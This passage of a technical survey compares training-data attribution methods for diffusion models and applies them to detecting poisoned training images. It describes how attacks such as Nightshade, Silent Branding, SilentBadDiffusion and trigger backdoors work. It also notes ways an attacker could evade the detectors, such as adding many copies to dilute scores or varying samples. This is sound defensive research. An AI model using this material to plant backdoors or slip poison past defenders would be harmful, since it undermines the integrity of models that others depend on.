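$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

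Its determinant is $5\times5-1\times1=24$, so its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{24}\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the query's gradient by this inverse gives $(5,-1)/24$, or about $(0.208,-0.042)$. Each sample's score is the inner product of its gradient with that vector.

| Sample | Gradient | Plain inner product with the query | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (clean) | (0, 2) | 0 | (0×5 − 2×1)/24 | −0.083 |
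| $b$ (clean) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1×5 − 1×1)/24 | 0.167 |
| $p$ (poisoned) | (2, 0) | 2 | (2×5 − 0×1)/24 | 0.417 |

The poisoned sample correctly ranks first. The effect of the inverse matrix is clearest for $a$, whose score is slightly negative even though its gradient is at right angles to the query's. Removing $a$ would let the second parameter rise. This would disturb the fit to $b$, which depends on both parameters, so the first parameter would fall slightly to compensate, lowering the query's loss.

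In the same example, an attacker who adds many similar samples lowers the score of each one. With ten copies of $p$, the top-left entry of the matrix becomes 41, the determinant becomes 204, and each copy scores $10/204=0.049$. The copies still rank above $a$ and $b$, whose scores shrink by the same factor, but a defender who had fixed a threshold of 0.1 in advance would miss all ten.

### What changes for a diffusion model

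TRAK was designed for classifiers, where each sample has one loss and the output of interest is one number. A diffusion model's loss varies with the timestep and the noise, so Georgiev and colleagues average each sample's loss over many random draws of both before taking the gradient.

The model's output is also as large as an image, so explaining every pixel separately would require one gradient per pixel for each training sample. Georgiev and colleagues instead use one gradient per training sample, which is enough because a sample affects training only through the gradient of its loss.

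It is less clear what to measure for the query. The natural choice is the probability that the model generates the query image, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that this probability is hard to compute for a diffusion model, and its gradient is even harder. Researchers therefore use an easier substitute, usually the training loss. The methods below differ largely in which substitute they use.

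### Checking scores against real retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers train a model on each of several random subsets of the training data, typically half of it each time. For each model, they add up the attribution scores of the samples in its subset to predict how well it will handle the query. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual performance on the query. It is 100% if the predictions put the models in the right order and around zero if they are no better than guessing. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 64 subsets and trained three models on each.

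In the three-sample example, the predictions would be 0.083 for a model trained on $a$ and $b$, 0.333 for $a$ and $p$, and 0.583 for $b$ and $p$. If the last model had the lowest loss on the query and the first had the highest, the LDS would be 100%.

Real scores are much lower, partly because training is random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried the most compute-intensive predictor possible, retraining one model on each subset and using its result to predict the average result of other models trained on the same subset. This predictor reached an LDS of only 50.3% on CIFAR-2 (5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes) and 41.2% on CIFAR-10, so an LDS in the twenties is better than it seems.

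A more serious weakness of the LDS for a defender is that it hardly ever compares a heavily poisoned model with a clean one. If a million samples include 500 poisoned ones, a random half will almost always contain between 220 and 280 of them. A more relevant test is to remove the highest-scoring samples, retrain, and check whether the generated image changes, and recent papers increasingly do this.

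### Journey TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS

Journey TRAK, Georgiev and colleagues' adaptation of TRAK, gives each training sample a separate score for every step of image generation. At each step, it estimates the finished image from the partly denoised one, adds noise at that step's level, and computes the loss on the result. It then attributes this loss to the training samples in the same way as TRAK.

Attribution scores at individual steps can show when a feature appears. In one example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 generated a horse. The chance that the final picture would contain a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500 (the steps count down to zero). Training images of horses began to dominate the top scores around step 575. After step 500, they also appeared among the most negative scores, probably because the picture was by then certain to contain a horse and the remaining steps determined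 other features, such as its colour.

Georgiev and colleagues also restricted the loss to a hand-drawn patch of the picture, and the top-scoring training images then matched only the object in the patch. In a Silent Branding attack, a defender could restrict the loss to the logo to look for the training images that contributed to it. Concept-TRAK, a later variant, scores samples for a single concept instead of a region.

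D-TRAK replaces the true loss, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$, with the squared size of the model's prediction, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, for both the training samples and the query, as if the true noise were always zero. The derivation doesn't justify this change, because the model never trained on that function, but it works much better. On generated CIFAR-2 images, it raised the LDS from 15.9% to 25.7%.

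Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The loss compares the model's prediction with the true noise. If removing a sample changes the prediction a great deal but leaves it just as far from the true noise, in a different direction, the loss stays the same even though the picture changes. Leaving the true noise out of the function removes this problem. This explanation does not show why the training samples' gradients should also come from the wrong function. Wang and colleagues tried the same substitution in their own method, which does not use TRAK's formula, and saw no comparable gain.

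The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) of Lin and colleagues follows from their explanation. It measures how far the predicted noise itself would shift if sample $i$ were missing:

$$\tau_i\approx\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To avoid retraining, the method treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters and estimates the change in the parameters with one step of Newton's method, which again uses an inverted kernel matrix. A small supporting experiment compared 60 generated images with the versions generated after removing 1,000 random training samples and retraining. The difference between the old and new images had a correlation of 0.485 with the change in predicted noise, but only 0.257 with the change in loss.

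Their LDS results on generated images, with 100 timesteps per sample, are below. The ArtBench sets contain paintings in two and five styles.

| LDS (%) | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Journey TRAK | 12.2 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
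| DAS | 30.7 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

The number of timesteps strongly affects some of these methods. With 10 timesteps instead of 100, TRAK's score on CIFAR-2 drops to 5.8%, while DAS still gets 20.9%.

DAS has a drawback for detecting poison that these tests do not measure. It squares the shift, so a sample that pushed the model away from the query can score as high as one that pushed it towards the query. In the dog case, the correctly captioned dog pictures pushed the model away from the cat, so some of them could appear near the top of the list alongside the poison. A defender would need a signed score such as TRAK's to separate the two.

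### K-FAC influence and TID

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the same loss and improved the estimate of the Hessian. They argue that TRAK's kernel matrix is a poor substitute for the Hessian in a diffusion model, since the two are equal only under a strict and unlikely condition on the loss. Their matrix treats the network as linear but keeps the exact curvature of the squared error.

They also avoid random projection by using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). For each layer of the network, K-FAC stores one matrix that describes the layer's inputs and another that describes the gradients at its outputs, and combines the two to approximate the layer's part of the Hessian. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million parameters, that part of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total. The drawback is that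 K-FAC ignores interactions between layers.

On CIFAR-2, K-FAC influence reached an LDS of 26.7%, against 20.9% for D-TRAK and 10.3% for TRAK. Its bigger advantage may be that it needs less tuning. All three methods add a small number, the damping factor, to the diagonal of a matrix so that they can invert it safely. With standard damping factors instead of the best ones, K-FAC influence still scored 26.2%, but TRAK fell to 1.3% and D-TRAK to 0.1%. Finding the best value requires retraining many models to measure the LDS, and a company that could afford that would have less need for attribution.

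K-FAC influence still makes systematic errors. It predicts that removing some groups of samples will lower the loss on a generated image, but in practice, removing data nearly always raises it. The company should therefore give little weight to a negative score for a clean dog picture. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions find important samples but do not accurately predict the size of the change.

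In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) combine ideas from DAS and K-FAC in a method called TID. The "score" in the title is the diffusion-theory term for the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable, not an attribution score. The model follows this direction at every step of generation. TID estimates how much the direction would shift, at noisy versions of the query, if a training sample were missing. For a model that predicts noise, this is the same quantity as in DAS up to a weighting, but the definition also covers newer kinds of diffusion model.

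TID still needs gradients for the training samples. It uses the same timesteps and noise for every training sample and query, so differences between scores come from the samples rather than from randomly drawn timesteps and noise. It also scales the gradients to equal length so samples with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

Liu and colleagues changed these choices one at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect on TID's accuracy:

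- Independent noise for each sample lowered it by 9.2%.
- Using the true loss lowered it by 9.3%, but D-TRAK's squared prediction lowered it by only 2.5%, which supports Lin and colleagues' explanation of why D-TRAK works.
- Keeping the original lengths of the gradients lowered it by 6.2%.
- A curvature matrix of the kind that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend lowered it by 5.1%.
- Restoring the terms that the exact derivation calls for, including the residual, changed it by less than 1%.

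The theoretically preferable matrix did worse here, and the terms that theory requires made no difference. The derivations are a good source of candidate formulas, but researchers have chosen among them largely by experiment.

### Unlearning the generated image

Another family of methods makes the model forget something and then observes what else it has forgotten. The obvious version would remove each training sample from the model in turn, which is still too expensive. Wang and colleagues reverse the roles. They adjust the model until it can no longer represent the generated picture, then measure the loss on every training sample before and after:

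$$\tau_i=\ell(z_i,\theta_{\text{unlearned}})-\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

A training sample whose loss has risen probably depended on the same parameters as the query. The method needs gradients only for the query, and for the training samples it runs the model forward and records the loss.

The three-sample example shows why the reversal is reasonable. One unlearning step moves the parameters by $(0.208,-0.042)$, the inverse matrix times the query's gradient. Each sample's loss then changes by approximately its gradient times that move, which is $-0.083$ for $a$, $0.167$ for $b$ and $0.417$ for $p$. These match TRAK's scores because swapping the two gradients in the formula doesn't change the result. The methods give different scores when unlearning takes several steps, since those steps can account for the curvature of the loss, which a linear estimate ignores.

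Unlearning that only raised the loss on the query would ruin the rest of the model, so Wang and colleagues penalize changes to parameters that matter for the training data and update only the parts of cross-attention that process the caption. They tested the method on a model trained on MS-COCO, a set of about 118,000 captioned photographs, by removing the 4,000 highest-scoring images for each query and retraining. The loss on the query rose by 0.0098, compared with 0.0096 for D-TRAK, 0.0071 for TRAK and 0.0035 after random removal. However, removing the images selected by D-TRAK changed the regenerated pictures more, measured pixel by pixel.

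Later comparisons were much less favourable. Serrà and colleagues reimplemented the method for a different type of model and found that it did barely better than random removal on all three of their datasets. They suspect that its formulation is suboptimal and its settings are hard to tune.

Their own method, MUCS, keeps the reversed roles, which they call mirrored unlearning. It goes on training the model on the ordinary dataset while raising the loss on the generated picture, and stops when that loss gets close to the loss of an untrained network. It then scores each training sample by its relative change in loss:

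$$\frac{\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\lvert\ell_{\text{after}}\rvert+\lvert\ell_{\text{before}}\rvert}$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09. MUCS averages this value over 100 combinations of timestep and noise, and uses the same 100 for every sample. Reusing the same combinations was the most important detail, since drawing new noise for each measurement lowered the results on MS-COCO by 19%.

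Murata and colleagues' GUDA unlearns training data without the reversal, one group at a time. For each group, such as an artistic style, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to behave as if that group had never been in the dataset. The group's score is the difference between how well the original and the copy fit the query. The copies can be reused, so a new query requires no further unlearning.

Murata and colleagues argue that adding up individual scores is no substitute for measuring a group's effect, because samples interact. If a training set contains ten identical samples, removing any one of them changes little while the other nine remain, so the ten individual effects can add up to far less than the effect of removing all ten. Poisoned samples also work as a group, so the sum of their individual scores can understate their combined effect.

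On CIFAR-10, GUDA picked the same most influential class as actual retraining for 72.7% of generated images, and took about two hours, while retraining took 207. But adding up DAS scores did almost as well, at 71.6%. CLIP similarity got 66.2%, D-TRAK got 60.9%, and TRAK got 11.8%, which is hardly better than chance. GUDA's lead over CLIP was wider on a harder task with 16 artistic styles, where GUDA got 45.6% and CLIP got 33.8%.

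GUDA needs the groups in advance, but a company defending its model doesn't know which samples belong together. It could group its pictures by the website or account they came from, but that would work only if the attacker had used few sources.

### Attribution compared with visual similarity

Searching the training set for similar pictures is the way to look for a picture's origins that takes the least compute. The search can compare pixels, or features from CLIP or from DINO, which learned to describe images without labels. Zhao and colleagues developed a better version that compares small patches at several scales, based on a formula for what an ideal diffusion model would do with the training data. On generated CIFAR-2 images, it reached an LDS of 15.9%, against 4.0% for CLIP. D-TRAK scored 18.8% in the same comparison, with 10 timesteps.

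None of these searches uses the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the same result for every model trained on the same data, which makes it a principled guess about influence. The guess is often good because a training image that resembles the output usually helped produce it.

Liu and colleagues made the most recent comparison of the families. For each method, they removed the 2% of training samples that it ranked highest for each query, retrained, and regenerated the pictures from the same noise. The results below are averages over four measures of image similarity. A value of 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after random removal, and 1 means the two cases were perfectly distinguishable. TIDE is a small network that they trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations, without computing gradients at query time.

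| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID and MUCS are the strongest methods in this comparison, but the researchers who developed both also ran the tests. The comparison does not include K-FAC influence as a complete method, and there are no LDS figures for TID or MUCS, so no single ranking covers all the methods.

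MS-COCO is the only one of the three datasets with captions, so it is the closest to the company's situation. Attribution has only a small advantage over similarity on this dataset, where DINO matches DAS and comes within 0.01 of MUCS. Similarity also seems to find samples that the other methods miss. When Serrà and colleagues combined MUCS with DINO, CLIP and a comparison of captions, their result on MS-COCO rose from 0.757 to 0.801.

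These tests all used clean data, where the pictures that influence an output usually look like it. With mismatched image-caption pairs, a search by image alone cannot separate the poisoned cats from the correctly captioned ones. Nightshade removes the resemblance entirely, since its poisoned pictures look like dogs while the generated picture shows a cat.

To save time, Lin and colleagues suggest using CLIP to pick the 1,000 training samples most similar to the query and computing attribution scores only for those. This popular shortcut is risky in a Nightshade attack because it could discard the poisoned samples before the attribution method scores them.

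## From a score to a verdict: when a training sample is influential because it is poisoned

An attribution method ranks the training samples for any query, whether or not there was an attack. When the company scores its dataset against the cat that its model drew for "a dog running in snow", some pictures have to come out on top, and they may be perfectly innocent. To call them poisoned, the company has to rely on four premises:

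1. The query shows the effect of an attack.
2. The poisoned samples contributed strongly to it.
3. The clean samples contributed less.
4. A cutoff on the scores separates the two groups.

### Testing the premises

The cat could be an ordinary mistake, so one wrong picture is weak evidence of poisoning. The company should generate many pictures from prompts about dogs and check whether cats keep appearing.

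A bad output is a more reliable query for finding poison than a known poisoned training sample. Li, Li and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers in *Δ-Influence* (2024; published in a journal in 2026 as *Delta-Influence*). They tested Witches' Brew, an attack that makes invisible changes to correctly labeled training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, they removed enough of the poison to stop the attack when they used that test image as the query. When they used a poisoned training image instead, they found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time. Both queries worked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They argue that the poisoned samples jointly cause the bad output but have weaker links to one another.

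Some poisoned samples contribute almost nothing to the attack. In the successful CIFAR-10 test, the method flagged only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images, and retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 instead, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The low scores for those 403 were probably correct, so a low score doesn't show that a sample is clean. However, the method's precision implies that it also flagged about 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have helped to stop the attack.

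Other samples matter but still score low because similar samples can replace them, as in Murata and colleagues' example of ten identical samples. Partly for this reason, *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) rejects retraining with one sample removed as the standard for judging attribution methods, and proposes judging them by how well they detect poisoned samples.

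Being rare can make a clean sample outscore a poisoned one. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, none of them poisoned. They adapted TracIn, which saves copies of the model during training, takes the inner product of a training sample's gradient and the query's gradient in each copy, and adds up the results. When the query was an airplane, zeros often ranked among the most influential samples because their gradients were unusually large.

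Typical images can score high too. Besides the clean cat pictures, a correctly captioned photograph of a dog in snow may score high because of the snow. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in language models trained with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The texts with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

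Duplicates are another innocent explanation. If a stock photograph appears on hundreds of websites, the dataset may contain hundreds of copies, and a model that has memorized the photograph can reproduce it. The copies caused that output, but there was no attacker.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the first three premises hold so well that a cutoff catches every poisoned sample and flags only 1% of the clean ones. If a dataset of one million images contains 100 poisoned ones, the detector flags those 100 and 9,999 clean images. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged images is poisoned. The general rule is

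$$\frac{\text{flagged and poisoned}}{\text{flagged and clean}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\times\frac{\text{number poisoned}}{\text{number clean}}$$

Here the detector's flag raises the odds that an image is poisoned by a factor of 100, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the flagged images to be poisoned.

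This problem is easy to miss on small benchmarks. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the same detector would raise 495 false alarms and have a precision of about 50%.

A person could check the 10,099 flagged images in about 28 hours at ten seconds each. That would work for mismatched pairs, but not for Nightshade samples.

The company also has to choose the cutoff without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Any detector that turns scores into a list of files needs a cutoff, including CopyrightShield.

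### Dividing out the size of the gradient

The three detection methods below address parts of this problem. They come from work on classifiers, and their developers did not test them on diffusion models, so detection rates for an image generator could be quite different.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) shows that common attribution methods can miss the poison even when it is obvious. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" as a simple form of poison. The models classified every new zero as an airplane. Models trained without the poison were close to guessing on new zeros, so the 150 zeros clearly caused the behaviour. But none of the four attribution methods they tried consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential samples,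 and influence functions ranked frogs first.

The cause is the size of the gradients. By the chain rule, a sample's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

where $a$ is the classifier's raw output. Once the model classifies a sample confidently and correctly, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. Models learn poison quickly because a trigger is usually an easy pattern to recognize. The poisoned samples therefore end up with tiny gradients, and their scores are low although they fully determine what the model does with the trigger.

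Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing each gradient by its length, which they call renormalization. Applied to TracIn, it gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i,z)=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{\langle g_i^{(t)},\,g_z^{(t)}\rangle}{\lVert g_i^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert g_z^{(t)}\rVert}$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ and $g_z^{(t)}$ are the gradients for the training sample and the query, computed with the copy of the model saved at step $t$. $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and $b$ is the number of samples in each step. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients.

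For example, if the query's gradient is (1, 0), a poisoned sample's is (0.01, 0) and a clean sample's is (3, 4), the inner products with the query are 0.01 for the poisoned sample and 3 for the clean one, so the clean sample scores far higher. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the poisoned sample ranks first. In the frog and airplane experiment, renormalization increased the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25, and the top five samples were then consistently zeros.

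The GAS-L variant normalizes each layer's gradient separately. In one model, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, which could mask evidence in the other layers.

In a diffusion model, the size of a gradient also depends heavily on the timestep. Xie and colleagues took 500 paintings that had low influence scores under their version of TracIn and recomputed the scores at the timestep where each painting's gradient was largest. The paintings moved by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. Dividing by the gradients' lengths greatly reduced this problem, and the handwritten zeros no longer dominated the results for airplanes.

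Normalizing also made the results more specific to each query. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Xie and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring images for each of 16 queries. The same few faces kept appearing before normalization, which raised the share of distinct images from 31% to 96%. Normalizing can therefore keep rare clean images from being wrongly flagged, as well as expose poisoned samples that the model has learned confidently, but the evidence that it exposes poison comes only from classifiers.

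### Finding the attack's target

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to find the output that an attacker wanted to change, through a procedure called FIT. An ordinary output has many weak influences and few strong ones, while an attacked output has an unusual number of very strong ones. For each suspicious output, FIT scores all the training samples and converts every score $v_i$ to

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\mathrm{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

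The term $Q$ measures the spread of the scores, and a group of extreme values cannot easily distort it. FIT then ranks the outputs by their $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the size of the smallest attack the defender hopes to find. If $\kappa$ is 10, a single unusually high score isn't enough to make an output look suspicious.

To check whether the query shows an attack, the company could compare the cat picture with other wrong pictures and see whether it has an unusually large group of strongly influential training samples. However, a memorized stock photograph with many copies in the training set would probably show a similar pattern.

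After choosing a target, the defender removes every sample whose $\sigma_i$ is above a cutoff, retrains the model, and checks whether the target still comes out wrong. If it does, the defender computes new scores and repeats these steps. The defender stops when the target no longer comes out wrong, and so doesn't have to guess in advance how much data to remove.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on four attacks. The speech attack adds a burst of noise to recordings of spoken digits so that the model classifies them as the next digit up. The image backdoor uses changed pixels or faint noise as its trigger. The other two attacks change the model's prediction for a chosen text or photograph without any trigger, using only 50 poisoned samples each. The results with GAS are below.

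| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before removal | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

The procedure doesn't stop until the analysed target is fixed, so attack success on that target was always zero afterwards. The effect on other targets is more informative. In the speech attack, success across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% after the defender had analysed just one. FIT was nearly perfect at finding the targets of three of the attacks, and for image poisoning it ranked the true target first about three times in four.

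Removing 0.02% of the clean data would mean only 200 false alarms in a million images. If the detector also caught 65 of 100 poisoned images, about a quarter of the flagged images would be poisoned, a far higher share than in the 1% example. But the procedure fully retrains the model in every round, which would take a great deal of compute for a large image generator.

FIT may also fail when poison makes up a large part of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned samples are then too common to stand out. That would probably make it ineffective against Silent Branding.

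### Delta-Influence

Li and colleagues look at how the scores change when the defender alters the query. Their method, Delta-Influence, starts with one misclassified image. The defender makes several altered copies, each with a random new label and a random change to the image, such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in colour. For every training sample $i$ and altered copy $g_j(z)$ of the query $z$, the defender then computes

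$$\Delta\mathrm{Infl}(i,j)=\mathrm{Infl}(i,\,g_j(z))-\mathrm{Infl}(i,\,z)$$

The method computes influence scores with EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation. Training on a poisoned sample makes the model associate the trigger with the attacker's label, so the sample's score should drop whenever an alteration breaks that association. Li and colleagues call this drop influence collapse. A clean sample's score may also drop under some alterations, but seldom under all. The method therefore flags a sample only if its score drops by more than a set threshold under nearly every alteration.

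The method was tested on classifiers trained on 50,000 images. The CIFAR-10 training set contained 500 poisoned images, and the CIFAR-100 set contained 125, or 350 when the attack was BadNet. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of an image and changes its label. Another attack, Frequency Trigger, also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern across the whole image.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC alone: precision | EK-FAC alone: recall | Delta-Influence: precision | Delta-Influence: recall |
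|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Frequency Trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Frequency Trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

When the model was retrained without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. EK-FAC by itself achieved this in three cases, as did activation clustering, a baseline that looks for a small separate group among the model's internal features for each class. The other three baselines were TRAK, a detector of frequency patterns, and spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in the internal features. TRAK was no better than chance against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 1.0%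 at a 1% poison rate.

Delta-Influence is therefore good at repairing a classifier but much worse at identifying poisoned files. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1% to 8% of the clean images. In a dataset of a million images, that would be roughly 11,000 to 84,000 false alarms.

Using several queries helps up to a point. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, precision against BadNet rose from 49.0% with one misclassified image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. If the false alarms had been independent, almost none would have appeared for all ten queries. Some clean images evidently cause false alarms repeatedly, so the company can't eliminate these false alarms just by generating more cat images.

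### Altering a prompt or a generated image

Detection depends heavily on the choice of alteration. Against BadNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found almost all the poisoned samples (97.5% recall) but also flagged many clean ones (4.0% precision). Changing only the image reduced the false alarms, raising precision to 14.4%, but recall fell to 68.9%.

An image generator has no class label, and the closest equivalent is the prompt. The company's query pairs a picture of a cat with a prompt about a dog, and the company can alter either one. If attribution scores work as intended, they should change roughly as follows.

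| Altered query | Poisoned cats captioned as dogs | Clean cats | Clean dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cat, prompt "a cat running in snow" | Fall | Hold or rise | Rise towards zero |
| Picture of a dog, original prompt | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Same cat, prompt "a dog running on a beach" | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Changing the word "dog" to "cat" looks like the best test because it should separate the poisoned samples from the clean cats, whereas replacing the cat with a dog would lower both groups' scores. Changing the snow to a beach is a useful control, since a sample whose score drops sharply after that change probably contributed the snow.

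Sindlinger and colleagues use a similar subtraction, which they call influence contrast, for language models. They take a training text's influence on a sentence and subtract its influence on a slightly different version, so that whatever the two sentences share should largely cancel. For a diffusion model, both queries should also use the same timesteps and noise, as in TID.

If the trigger is unfamiliar, the company would first have to find a change to the prompt that stops the attack, though a very small one can be enough. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), an attack made a model draw a chow chow dog when prompted with "beautiful car". Misspelling the prompt as "beautful car" made the model draw a car again, and small changes of this kind reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

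Other attacks also affect words with similar meanings, as Nightshade does with "dog" and "puppy". *PEPPER* (2025) therefore uses a language model to replace phrases with others, such as "beige beverage", that are distant in meaning but describe a similar picture.

Changing the prompt too much is also a problem. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) tested heavy rewording against an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. The attack still succeeded 35% of the time, and the rewording badly damaged images from harmless prompts. If an alteration ruins the whole image, the scores of clean samples could collapse along with those of the poison. All three papers measured changes in the generated images, not in attribution scores.

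For SilentBadDiffusion, the company could delete one phrase from the prompt at a time. Removing "red eyes" should lower the scores of the poisoned samples that contain the eyes, but not of those that contain the plant bulb. The rule requiring a score to drop under nearly every alteration would then miss most of the poison, so the company would have to judge each phrase separately.

Silent Branding has no trigger, so changing the prompt would not help. The company could instead use an inpainting model to erase the logo from the generated picture, then compare the scores for the two versions. The backpack and the hill are the same in both, so the difference should come mainly from the logo.

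### Starting from verified poison

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use similarity instead of influence. The defender needs a few training images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned and a few confirmed as clean. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, turns each image into a vector. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned with a weighted vote:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

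The sum is over the confirmed images, where $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is $s_{ij}$, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest images get. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. It doesn't require a bad output or the poisoned model, and it processed 50,000 images in four minutes.

Given two confirmed poisoned images and 20 clean ones, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 across nine settings of three attacks. After the images SAGE flagged were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, but 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The clean examples have to cover all the classes, because when they were chosen at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

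It did less well on other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four attacks with a trigger, it lowered success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

One of the three attacks on CIFAR-10 was Witches' Brew, which Han and colleagues call Gradient Matching. At one common strength, SAGE found about 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 417 clean ones. Delta-Influence found 97 and flagged about 2,800 clean ones. The two experiments differ in their details, but the gap makes sense because most of the poison in this attack has little effect on the bad output. Its influence is too low to justify flagging it, but similarity can still show that it came from the same attacker.

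*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also found that similarity between the model's internal representations can detect poison more reliably than influence functions. Influence functions worked well when the training data contained one trigger, but their accuracy fell sharply when it contained several, while the similarity method remained fairly accurate.

SAGE has the base-rate problem too. Its false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was between about 0.5% and 1%, which would mean 5,500 to 10,000 false alarms in a million images. Someone must also find the first poisoned samples before SAGE can search for the rest. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. Attribution could help by giving an expert a short list to inspect. An attacker could still weaken SAGE's search by varying the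 samples enough.

The method would need a different network for the dog case, because SAGE compares only images. A version for image generators would have to compare each picture together with its caption.

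## CopyrightShield: an attribution-based detector tested on diffusion models

The detectors in the last section come from work on classifiers, but Guo and colleagues built CopyrightShield for image generators and tested it on Stable Diffusion. It targets SilentBadDiffusion, the attack that spreads the parts of a protected picture over many harmless-looking training images. The first version, from 2024, scored training samples by visual similarity alone. The version presented at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in October 2025 uses attribution scores. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much attribution helps.

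### Copied features stay in place

SilentBadDiffusion builds each poisoned image around an element of the protected picture, such as a creature's red eyes, and normally keeps that element in its original position. Cross-attention links the words "red eyes" in the caption to locations in the image, so the model can learn where to draw the eyes and what they look like.

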